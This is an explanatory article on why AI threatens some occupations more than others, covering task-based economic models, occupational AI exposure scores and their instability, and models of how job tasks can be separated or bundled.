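# Why AI threatens some occupations more than others: tasks, markets and professional identity

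## What it means for AI to threaten an occupation

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do or greatly speed up much of the work in many occupations, but the people in those occupations have not fared alike. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts both customer service representatives and web developers among the 206 occupations most exposed to AI, as TechInformed reported. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) gives scores based on records of actual AI use, with customer service representatives at 70.1 per cent and computer programmers, whose occupation is closely related to web development, at 74.5 per cent. Yet in the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), office and administrative support, which includes customer service, shrinks by 4.0 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while computer and mathematical occupations grow by 7.3 per cent, about twice as fast as employment as a whole.

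Why would a technology threaten one occupation more than another if it is about equally useful in both? And how could anyone predict the threat to a given occupation before it appears in the employment figures?

### Jobs as sets of tasks

Economists usually begin with tasks. A task is a single activity, such as reconciling a bank statement, and an occupation is a group of jobs with roughly the same set of tasks. New technology usually takes over only some of an occupation's tasks at a time, and the effect on workers depends on what happens to the rest.

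*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) used this idea to explain how computers had changed work. Computers at the time followed instructions that a programmer had written in advance for every contingency. The paper therefore called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and "non-routine" if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. Long calculations were routine in this sense even though people find them hard, and reading a scrawled cheque was non-routine. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the underlying point in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." For example, most adults can steer a car through city traffic, but hardly any of them could list the rules they steer by.

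| Kind of task | Examples from Autor and colleagues | Effect they expected from computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with information | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller service | Computers replace many workers |
| Routine, manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Machines replace many workers |
| Non-routine, analytic or interactive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing | Computers make workers more valuable |
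| Non-routine, manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way |

The claim that computers make some workers more valuable comes from a simple mathematical model. Let *R* be routine labour, *C* computers and *N* non-routine labour. Output is *Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β, where β lies between 0 and 1. Because *R* and *C* are added together, computers can fully replace routine workers, so the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of the computing that would replace it. The *N* term multiplies the *R* + *C* term, so more computing raises how much each non-routine worker adds to output. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the non-routine one.

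American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model well. On a scale where the 1960 average is 50, routine cognitive work fell to 44 by 1998 and non-routine interactive work rose to 62. Almost half of the estimated effect on demand for graduates came from changes in the work done under the same job titles, which a count of job titles alone would miss.

The rule held for about forty years, until the technology changed. Developers don't write out the steps for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They train it on enormous numbers of examples until it can produce similar work. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) points out that such models pick up tacit knowledge, which older computers would have needed to do non-routine work. The 2003 table put legal writing and medical diagnosis among the safe tasks, but AI now drafts contracts and supports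 diagnoses. Autor also considered AI untrustworthy with facts and numbers, the old strengths of computers. That view has held up less well, since the systems of late 2026 write and test working software, though they still make confident mistakes.

AI also gives different people reason to worry than computers did. Computers mostly took over clerical and production work, whereas in the studies reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), occupations with higher wages tend to be more exposed to AI.

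### What happens after a machine takes over a task

Losing a task need not mean losing jobs. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) separate three effects of automation. Machines take over work that people did, so employers need fewer people for the same output (the displacement effect). The work gets cheaper, which can lead customers to buy more of it or leave them with money to spend on other things (the productivity effect). And new tasks appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

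Suppose 100 people answer a company's customer enquiries and a chatbot takes over 40 per cent of them. Sixty people can now handle the rest. Support has become cheaper, so the company extends it to customers who used to get only a manual, and enquiries grow by a quarter. The company then needs 75 people to answer enquiries. It also needs people to write the chatbot's reference material and review its mistakes. If that takes ten people, the company ends up with 85 jobs.

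But those ten may be technical writers or software staff rather than customer service representatives, in which case the occupation has shrunk from 100 to 75, whatever the company's total headcount. The claim that technology has always created new work is correct, but it makes such losses easy to overlook. Autor recalls that factories eliminated the jobs of Britain's handloom weavers quite rapidly after 1815. Industrial productivity surged, but working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

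The three effects don't necessarily balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces is particularly bad for labour, because it takes away the task while barely lowering prices.

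### Exposure is not a forecast

Exposure is the share of an occupation's work that AI could do or greatly speed up. Observed exposure is the share for which AI use appears in usage records, and it is usually much smaller. According to Euronews, AI could in theory help with 85 per cent of the work in architecture and engineering, but actual use is about a twentieth of that.

Neither number is an estimate of how many people will lose their jobs, though the public has readily treated such numbers as one at least since Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a "very high" rating does not necessarily mean that employment will decline, and that a "low" one does not make an occupation safe. The categories also combine automation,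 in which AI performs a task in place of a worker, and augmentation, in which AI helps a worker who still performs it.

AI can improve a job by automating part of it, and it can reduce the number of jobs even when it only augments workers. The economist Joshua Gans describes a radiologist whom AI relieves of routine triage (Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*). The radiologist can then give more attention to difficult diagnoses, and the job as a whole may improve. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, considers lawyers who remain legally necessary but can each handle far more work with AI's help. If clients do not buy much more legal work at the lower price, the profession needs fewer lawyers.

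Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 per cent. Gans treats this as a real possibility and asks what it depends on. The remaining work might expand to fill the day and make each worker far more productive, or it might stay the same size, so that fewer people could handle it.

Richmond tried to get beyond exposure by also considering whether a person must still deliver or answer for the work, and how much demand would grow if the work became cheaper. On this basis, 18 per cent of American jobs face a relatively high risk of automation in the short term, 24 per cent will reorganise and may shrink, 12 per cent could grow and 46 per cent will see less immediate change. The approach is sensible, but its classification of occupations is shaky. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits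 less doom and gloom* (2026) lists software developers among the occupations that could grow, but nine days later OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gave them as an example of an occupation that will reorganise. The demand estimates came from asking a language model how buyers would react, so they are closer to informed guesses than to measurements.

### Five kinds of threat

So far "threat" has mostly meant fewer jobs. It can also mean lower pay, fewer openings for beginners, work that is duller or leaves less to the worker's judgement, or a loss of status. An occupation can suffer one of these without the others.

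Employment and pay in an occupation can move in opposite directions. *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), compares American taxi drivers with proofreaders. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 40 per cent above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249 per cent above it in 2018. Over the same 18 years, their pay fell by 5 per cent relative to other occupations. Employment of proofreaders fell from 17 per cent below its 1980 level to 60 per cent below, but their relative pay rose by 15 per cent between 1980 and 2018. Spelling checkers had taken over the easy part of proofreading and left the hard part. Navigation software had made it possible to drive a taxi without knowing the city, which helped people who wanted to become drivers but hurt those who had spent years learning the streets.

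Employment totals can hide a loss of openings for beginners, because a company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* reports no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but some signs that employers in exposed occupations have slowed their hiring of young people. By September 2025, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had gathered mixed evidence: American companies that adopted AI had cut junior hiring by 13 per cent, while in Denmark the economic effects were below 1 per cent.

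Changes in the quality of work are harder still to see. Factories broke up the craft of artisans, who had both decided how to do their work and carried it out. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor described workers who received complete written instructions for each task at least a day ahead. AI could similarly reduce an office worker's role to approving what a system has produced. It could also leave workers more time for the parts of the job they enjoy. Gans imagines a software engineer who hands over documentation and routine debugging and spends the time on a tool they love building. Payroll records would look much the same in either case, and they would not show whether the working day had become longer or more intense.

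Standing is the respect that members of an occupation receive for their skills. It often rises and falls with pay, since both depend partly on the skill being scarce, but one can change without the other. A translator who keeps the same fee for correcting machine output may still feel that clients no longer see translation as a craft. Such a loss matters for predicting resistance to AI as well as for morale, because people may resist a tool that doesn't reduce their income.

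### Questions for judging an occupation

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. Someone gives them a goal, and they plan the steps, use software tools and check the result. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still cannot install wiring or repair a pipe. Official measures lag well behind these abilities. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its exposure categories in August 2026, but the theoretical scores behind them assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023.

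AI agents also put some strain on the task model. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, object that economists picture AI taking over tasks one at a time while a person coordinates the rest. They imagine software that closes a company's monthly books at 80 per cent of a bookkeeper's quality, with one human reviewer for every fifty such agents. An employer would then have little reason to keep bookkeepers for the remaining fifth of the work. Their numerical forecasts depend heavily on assumed adoption rates, but the objection is a good one. Anyone assessing the threat to an occupation now has to examine whether AI could coordinate the tasks as well as perform them.

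Gans proposes six questions for turning exposure into a forecast, mostly about tasks, expertise, the redesign of jobs and demand. Buyers and the workers themselves need a larger place, since either can stop or hasten a change that looks technically settled. An assessor can take the questions in this order:

1. What tasks make up the occupation, and which of them can AI do? If most of the working week goes on things AI cannot do, the direct threat is small.
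2. Can an employer separate those tasks from the others? Where splitting the job is costly, AI may do half the work and still leave the employer needing a whole person.
3. Does AI take the expert tasks or the simple ones? Taxi drivers and proofreaders show that this can decide whether pay or the number of jobs suffers.
4. Will people buy more of the work once it is cheaper? If sales grow faster than output per worker, the occupation can expand while AI does more and more of it.
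5. Who buys the work, and are they free to take it from AI? Court reporters rank near the top on some measures of exposure, but Richmond notes that most jurisdictions still require a human to certify the transcript.
6. How will the members of the occupation respond? People who control training, licences or the everyday use of a tool can delay it or reshape it, and what they defend may be their idea of proper work more than their income.

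## Listing an occupation's tasks and scoring them

Judging how much of an occupation's work AI could do starts with a list of its tasks. The usual source for American occupations is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor and based partly on surveys of workers. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and contains 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The task descriptions are short, such as "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems" for computer systems engineers.

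The assessor then labels each task according to what AI can do for it, weights it by the time it takes, and adds up the results.

### Labelling the tasks

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues introduced the labels that most later scores use. They gave each task one of three main labels, depending on whether a large language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for the task by at least half without lowering the quality.

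- No exposure: AI would not halve the time. Carrying furniture is an obvious case.
- Direct exposure: a chatbot alone would halve it, as it might for drafting a routine letter.
- Exposure with added software: the model would halve the time only if somebody connected it to other tools. To answer a question about a customer's order, for instance, it would need access to the order records.

A further label covers tasks that depend on understanding images, and most researchers score it like exposure with added software.

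Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, apply the labels. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) report in *Nine Raters, One Index* that the people and the model agreed on 66 per cent of 2,087 work activities. That is respectable for such a vague question, but they disagreed on a third.

The test measures speed, so it doesn't show who will do the task afterwards. A letter that used to take 25 minutes to write and now takes 10 minutes to check counts as directly exposed, and so does a task that AI can finish without anyone checking the result.

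### Weighting and adding up

A directly exposed task scores 1 and an unexposed task scores 0. A task that needs added software scores δ, a number between 0 and 1 that the assessor chooses. An occupation's exposure is the sum of *w* × *s* over all its tasks, where *w* is a task's share of working time and *s* is its score.

Take an imaginary office administrator with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Label | Software counts for nothing (δ = 0) | Half (δ = 0.5) | Full (δ = 1) |
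|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters and reports | 0.4 | Direct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Updating customer records | 0.3 | With software | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Receiving visitors | 0.2 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Summarising documents | 0.1 | Direct | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exposure | 1.0 | | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A score of 0.80 means that AI could at least halve the time spent on tasks that fill 80 per cent of the week, not that it could do 80 per cent of the job. This would save at least 40 per cent of the week.

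The value of δ expresses how much credit to give for software that may not exist yet, so no measurement can settle it. Most researchers use one half. The choice greatly affects how many workers are reported as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used the 2023 labels throughout to count the Americans in occupations scoring above 0.5. There were 5.5 million if software-dependent tasks counted for nothing, 36.2 million if they counted half and 74.1 million if they counted in full.

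The time weights are estimates too. Eloundou and colleagues distinguished only between core and supplementary tasks. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to estimate how much time each task takes, whereas Mouchel and colleagues estimated it from workers' reports to O*NET of how often they do each task. The workers' reports seem the better basis, although they still yield an average for the occupation. Henseke and colleagues used a British survey in which individual workers rate the importance of their tasks, so two people with the same job title can have different scores.

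Task lists leave out some work. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that O*NET has no separate category for the data workers whose labour goes into AI systems, and that its descriptions reflect American workplaces. Researchers in other countries have to match their occupations to American ones, and some occupations have no good match. Adding up the tasks also makes sense only if each can be treated separately, which is doubtful for jobs that are hard to split.

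### Patents, abilities and usage records

Webb (2020) scored occupations by how much the descriptions of their tasks overlapped with the text of AI patents, rather than by whether AI could halve the time those tasks take. Patents show what inventors have been trying to build, and this method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what AI can do. But many patented inventions never reach a workplace, and patents from before 2020 are a poor guide to what chatbots can do.

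Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) scored occupations by the abilities they require. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, they asked people in an online survey whether each of ten applications of AI was related to those abilities. An occupation that depends heavily on the related abilities gets a high score. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the index covers 774 occupations. Since many occupations require the same abilities, the method does not need a separate judgement for every task. But AI can be good at something related to an ability without being able to do any particular job that uses it.

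A more direct approach is to give AI real work and grade the results. Lund and colleagues describe the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on projects from professionals who work remotely. In 2025 the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably. That result is too old to be a good measure of current agents, but researchers can repeat the test with each new model. However, collecting and grading realistic projects for hundreds of occupations takes a lot of work.

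Usage records show what people already do with AI. To build them, a company has to match each conversation to a task. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), Anthropic uses a program that represents the conversation and the O*NET task descriptions as points in the same mathematical space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The program then assigns the conversation to the nearest task.

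Anthropic turns these records into its measure of observed exposure. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and if the 2023 labels rated it as exposed, directly or with software. Fully automated use counts in full, and use in which a person still does part of the task counts half. Suppose people often use Claude to write letters but always revise the drafts, companies have fully automated summarising documents, and nobody uses Claude to update customer records. The office administrator's observed exposure is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30, compared with a theoretical score of 0.65.

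The real gaps between theoretical and observed exposure are often larger. In March 2026 Anthropic put theoretical exposure in computer and mathematical occupations at 94 per cent and observed exposure at 33 per cent. About 30 per cent of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had an observed exposure of zero. Some of the gap comes from tasks that AI could do but people do not give it. For instance, the 2023 labels rate authorising drug refills as directly exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

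The gap also depends on who uses Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 per cent of American employment, but Yin and Ogut report that they generate 32 per cent of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52 per cent of those in its business channel. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 per cent of employment but generate 0.7 per cent of conversations. A lawyer who uses a specialised legal product does not appear in the records. Low observed exposure may therefore mean that AI is of little use in an occupation, or only that its members use other AI products.

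Yin and Ogut also switched between Anthropic's consumer and business data while keeping the rest of their analysis the same. The estimated effect of exposure on employment changed sign in every release for which they had both. Their measure uses each occupation's share of conversations, while Anthropic mainly checks whether a task's usage has passed a minimum, so the published scores may be less sensitive to the choice of data. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat usage on one platform as a fixed property of an occupation.

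### The official categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics combined several of these approaches in the exposure categories it published in August 2026. It used three theoretical measures, including those by Felten and colleagues and by Eloundou and colleagues, and two based on usage, from Anthropic and Microsoft. Microsoft's measure also accounts for whether its Copilot assistant succeeded at the activity.

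For each measure, the bureau ranked the occupations from least to most exposed. It then calculated each occupation's median rank on the theoretical measures and its median rank on the usage measures, and used an algorithm to sort 831 occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high.

Using ranks prevents a measure with generally high scores from dominating the result. It also makes the categories purely relative, so if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, no occupation would change category.

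Three of the five sources rest on the same 2023 test, because one of the theoretical measures applies the Eloundou labels with an even older model, GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's measure excludes tasks that are unexposed under those labels. The categories are a reasonable starting point for comparing occupations, but agreement between the sources is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

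### Different models give different scores

Labelling nearly 19,000 tasks by hand is slow, so researchers usually have an AI model do it. How much do the labels depend on which model they use?

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models apply the Eloundou labels to the same tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that the averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that the models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the example of accountants, whom Claude 4.5 rated as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 ranked much lower.

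Summaries of this research have mixed up two ranges. The range from 14 to 51 per cent is for the average exposure of occupations. Northwestern University gives a wider range, from 3 to 51 per cent, for the share of occupations at high risk. Yin's own opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14 to 51 per cent as the range for the share of highly exposed occupations.

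Shares of "highly exposed" jobs are especially unstable because they depend on a cut-off. If many occupations score between 0.50 and 0.55, a model that scored every task slightly lower would move them all below 0.5, even if it ranked them in the same order. Henseke and colleagues asked nine models to rate 44 tasks in each of 25 groups of occupations, this time with a 25 per cent time saving as the test. Depending on the model, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent.

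The order of the jobs was much more stable. The rank correlation between any two of the nine models was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", but this is hard to reconcile with her later work. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) reports correlations above 0.88 between scores from the four models that the university names. An assessor can therefore put some trust in a statement that one occupation is more exposed than another, provided the difference is large, but far less in the claim that 40 per cent of jobs are highly exposed.

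In some studies, the choice of model can also change the conclusion about employment. When Yin and colleagues compared individual workers, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold between models. When they compared counties, one model's scores produced a statistically significant fall in employment, and another's produced a rise that was not statistically significant. Yin's opinion piece calls the second result a prediction of "employment gains", which is too strong. Henseke and colleagues found that the result for pay in Britain had the same direction with all nine models. For job advertisements, once they allowed for whether people could do the work remotely, seven models gave a positive association with exposure and two gave a small negative one.

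In the British study, averaging the ratings of nine models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96. The models should include different versions from the same company, because Henseke and colleagues found that changing the version altered the ratings as much as changing the company. But averaging cannot remove mistakes that all the models share, and they may well share some because they were trained on much of the same writing about AI.

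A clearer question might do more to reduce disagreement between scorers. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* asked models how feasible it would be for AI to learn a task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with feedback). The main model's scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of each of two other models. This suggests that some of the disagreement over the Eloundou labels comes from the wording of the test, but it doesn't show that the new scores are right.

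### Are the scores just measuring desk work?

Ogut and Yin compared six exposure measures: ratings by four language models, Felten's index and Webb's patent scores. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a common quantity behind several measurements. Webb's scores had a correlation of 0.07 with that quantity, while the other five measures had correlations of at least 0.90.

This common quantity is largely how much of a job is desk work. Ogut and Yin took 232 characteristics of occupations from O*NET, with no information about AI, and looked for the main dimension along which occupations differ. It ran from reading comprehension, programming and the use of email at one end to manual dexterity, strength and repair work at the other. An occupation's place on this scale correlated strongly with its AI exposure, so someone could have produced much of the exposure ranking without knowing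 anything about language models.

Language models are more useful at a desk than on a building site, so it makes sense that desk jobs get higher scores. But desk jobs also differ from other jobs in many other ways, which makes the scores hard to use as evidence. Anything else that happened to office work after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Henseke and colleagues found that, with all nine models, British job advertisements appeared to fall more in exposed occupations after 2022, but the pattern disappeared when they accounted for remote work.

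In Ogut and Yin's data, higher exposure on Webb's index went with a small rise in employment after 2022 that was indistinguishable from zero, while higher exposure on any of the other five measures went with a significant fall. Ogut and Yin argue that patents measure a different kind of exposure, and the near-zero correlation supports them, so averaging all six would be a mistake. An assessor needs to check that scores are meant to measure the same thing before combining them.

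### Old labels and new evidence

The 2023 labels describe AI that mostly wrote text in a chat window. The model needed added software to look something up in a browser and enter it in a spreadsheet. The AI agents of 2026 can do this with ordinary office programs and the worker's own access, so many such tasks should now count as directly exposed. Yet studies published in 2026 still use the old labels, often without repeating Eloundou and colleagues' warnings about them.

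Simply asking a newer model does not solve the problem, because its answer depends on what it happened to learn in training, and partly on chance. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. More than 20 per cent of the labels changed. (The ranking of whole jobs is steadier than this, because random errors in the labels partly cancel out.)

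They proposed giving the model evidence to read before it labels each task. A search program retrieves recent news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do in that task. With this evidence, less than 1.6 per cent of the labels changed with the temperature. When the labels given with and without evidence differed, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based version in over 72 per cent of cases. The human preferences are some evidence that those labels are better, but people may favour an answer because it comes with a well-sourced explanation. In their later paper, Mouchel and colleagues declined to treat such comparisons as evidence because they had selected the examples themselves.

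That later paper is more thorough. Seven models read up to five passages about each task, divided the task into smaller steps, and labeled it according to the step that takes up most of the time, so a task no longer counted as exposed merely because AI could help with a minor part of it.

The average exposure score fell from 0.35 to 0.31 despite three years of rapid progress. The share of tasks rated as directly exposed rose above its 2023 level of 13.5 per cent for six of the seven models. But the share of tasks that needed added software or image understanding, which count for half in the score, fell from 41.4 per cent to between 12 and 24 per cent, depending on the model.

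Whether the new labels raise or lower the number of highly exposed workers therefore depends again on δ. If only direct exposure counts, the number of Americans in occupations above 0.5 rises from 5.5 million to 13.9 million. If software-dependent exposure counts in full, it falls from 74.1 million to 48.7 million. The old labels understate what AI agents can do without special software, but they also overstate how many tasks such software would speed up enough to halve the time, according to the newer models' labels.

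Mouchel and colleagues checked the scores against Claude usage to see whether the retrieved evidence had made them more accurate. Given one task that people use Claude for and one that they don't, both rated as feasible in 2023, the old labels put the two in the right order 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The new scores did so 64 to 67 per cent of the time, but those made without the evidence did at least as well as those made with it. The improvement must therefore have come from the newer models and the updated definitions. The retrieved passages and the instructions that came with them mainly lowered the scores, from an average of 0.47 to 0.31.

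It is unclear whether the lower average is closer to the truth. News coverage is uneven, so a lack of articles about AI in an obscure trade is weak evidence that AI would be useless there. Mouchel and colleagues also released a version adjusted to fit Claude usage more closely, but it rated nearly a quarter of the tasks for which people were already using Claude as having no exposure. Some of those people may be saving less than half their time, but the share is high enough to make a low score doubtful without other evidence.

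The adjusted version also changes the scores of particular occupations. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. The new definitions treat a task as unexposed if it has to happen in person, so the court reporters' lower score may reflect how courts run their proceedings as well as the limits of speech recognition. A rule that requires a human does protect an occupation, but an assessor who includes it in the score and considers it again when asking who buys the work will count it twice.

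### When AI can help with almost everything on a computer

Even on the 2023 labels, theoretical exposure is 94 per cent in computer and mathematical occupations and 90 per cent in office and administrative support. As agents improve, most desk jobs will score near the top of the scale, so the scores will be less useful for distinguishing between them.

Small differences in exposure scores near the top of the scale can matter a great deal, and they are far smaller than the disagreements between the models that produce the scores. If AI halves the time for every exposed task, an occupation with an exposure of 0.90 needs 55 per cent of its original hours to produce the same output, and one with an exposure of 0.95 needs 52.5 per cent. But if AI takes over the exposed tasks entirely, the first occupation still needs 10 per cent of its original hours, twice the share that the second needs.

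The halving test was a sensible choice when the question was whether AI could help at all, but it now groups together too many different tasks. More useful questions are whether AI can finish the task unattended, how long a person needs to check the result, and how much harm a mistake would do. Usage records provide part of this information, because they show whether people hand over a task or keep working on it. In Anthropic's comparison, occupations with 10 percentage points more observed exposure had projected employment growth that was 0.6 points lower, while theoretical exposure alone showed no such relationship. The link is slight, and it is with official projections rather than actual employment. Yin and Ogut found that it shrank by almost half when they corrected for who uses Claude. Still, it suggests that data on how people use AI contains information that a capability score lacks.

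Tasks that score zero also deserve more attention than they usually get. The office administrator spends a fifth of the week receiving visitors, which scores zero, and this matters more than whether the job's exposure is 0.65 or 0.80. That work might keep a person in the job, or the employer might give it to someone else.

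## Judging whether the tasks can be separated

Suppose AI can do everything the office administrator does except receive visitors. If the company rents a floor in a building with a staffed front desk, visitors can report there and the job disappears. But the visitors may be worried clients who want to discuss a letter, and the administrator can help because they wrote it and know the client's history. The employer would then have good reason to keep one person to write letters and receive visitors, even though the job's exposure score is the same in both offices.

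A sum of task scores cannot distinguish these cases because it counts each task separately. Using it means assuming that handing one task to AI does not change the value of the others, and that someone else can take over the remaining tasks at no extra cost.

### When one bad task spoils the result

In many jobs, the value of doing one task well depends on how well the others are done. Flawless surgery on the wrong knee is worthless, and a well-drafted contract with the wrong price in it may be worse than no contract. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, therefore multiply the qualities of a job's tasks instead of adding them. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

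In one model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among a job's tasks. A machine can do any task at a fixed quality, and the worker then spends the freed time on the remaining tasks. Suppose there are *n* tasks and *h* hours, and a machine of quality θ does *k* of the tasks. If the worker's quality on a task equals the hours spent on it, output is θ^*k* × (*h*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*), as long as the worker has at least one task left.

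Take four tasks, four hours and a machine quality of 0.8, and leave out the cost of the machines:

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.8 × 1.33³ | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8² × 2² | 2.56 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8³ × 4 | 2.05 |
| 4 | none left | 0.8⁴ | 0.41 |

The machine is worse than the worker at every task, yet automating two of them raises output to more than two and a half times its old level. This is the focus effect: the worker now has two hours rather than one for each remaining task, and the improvements multiply through the whole job. Automating a third task lowers output from that level, because the machine's 0.8 replaces work that the worker had begun to do at a quality of 2. Automating the fourth leaves output at less than half its original level.

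Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. But if output is proportional to the number of workers and demand stays the same, an employer whose staff each produce 2.56 times as much as before needs only 39 per cent of them. Simply counting tasks, with two of four automated, would have suggested keeping half. The model establishes that each remaining worker is worth more, but how many remain depends on demand.

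Companies may also automate several tasks at once. Suppose the machine works as well as the worker originally did, at a quality of 1, and each automated task costs 1.45 in units of output. Automating one task raises output by 1.37, which doesn't cover the cost. Automating two raises it by 3 and costs 2.90. A company could therefore sensibly leave a job alone for years and then automate half of it at once, even though the technology had improved gradually.

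Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei thought concentrating on the last 10 per cent of a job could multiply people's productivity by ten. If a worker has ten hours for ten equal tasks and nine are automated, output does rise tenfold when the machine matches the worker's original quality. At 80 per cent of that quality, output rises by only 34 per cent, because the shortfalls in the nine automated tasks compound.

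### Does the freed time improve the work?

All these gains depend on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality. This is roughly believable for some work, at least up to a point. For example, a negotiator with two days to prepare may do much better than one with a single day. But a payroll clerk can't improve a correct payslip by spending another hour on it.

If quality rises only with the square root of the hours, automating two tasks in the example gives 1.28 instead of 2.56, and automating three gives 1.02, barely more than at the start. If quality cannot rise above 1 at all, automating two tasks lowers the quality of the job to 0.64. The worker can then use the two spare hours to serve a second customer. An employer with no second customer can manage with half the staff, as the sum of task scores implied. An assessor therefore has to find out whether workers would use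 the freed time to improve their work or to do more of it.

Workers may not spend the time AI saves on their most valuable task. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports survey evidence that AI users took some of it as leisure at work, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time. This is good for them and reduces the focus effect only slightly. In the same survey, about 70 per cent of a user's total time saving came from a single task, which fits AI clearing away one part of a job better than AI speeding up every part.

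People also put extra time into what they like doing. Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* models an employer who can set a minimum amount of paid time for each task but cannot stop workers from adding more to the ones they enjoy. The software engineer with a beloved tool, for instance, might keep polishing it while customers wait for a repair. The employer may then want to automate the enjoyable task just to stop workers from spending so long on it.

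Not everyone can switch to different tasks, either. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that most economic models let workers move effort between tasks without any cost, and found only one earlier model with a cost that was neither zero nor prohibitive. But someone who is excellent at research and poor with clients gains little from a job that has become mostly client meetings. For this reason, Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, make the effect on a worker's pay depend on all of that worker's skills. They estimate that moderate exposure to generative AI benefits workers on average, but that average can include people whose best skill is the one AI has taken over.

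### Strong and weak bundles

The O-ring model explains why the value of doing one task well depends on how well the others are done. It doesn't explain why one person should do them all, since two specialists could each do half of a job to a high standard. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) observe that employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, and ask what it costs to split a bundle.

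In their model, a job consists of two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one of them, leaving the job intact, or do that task alone while a person does the other. If splitting the job is cheap, the bundle is weak: AI does one task, the human job narrows, and employment falls unless demand grows enough. When splitting is expensive, the bundle is strong, so AI improves the performance of a worker who still provides the complete service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

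Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job, and online booking took them over. Garicano reports in *The task is not the job* that employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com boom. The agents who stayed moved towards luxury trips and charged fees for planning. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

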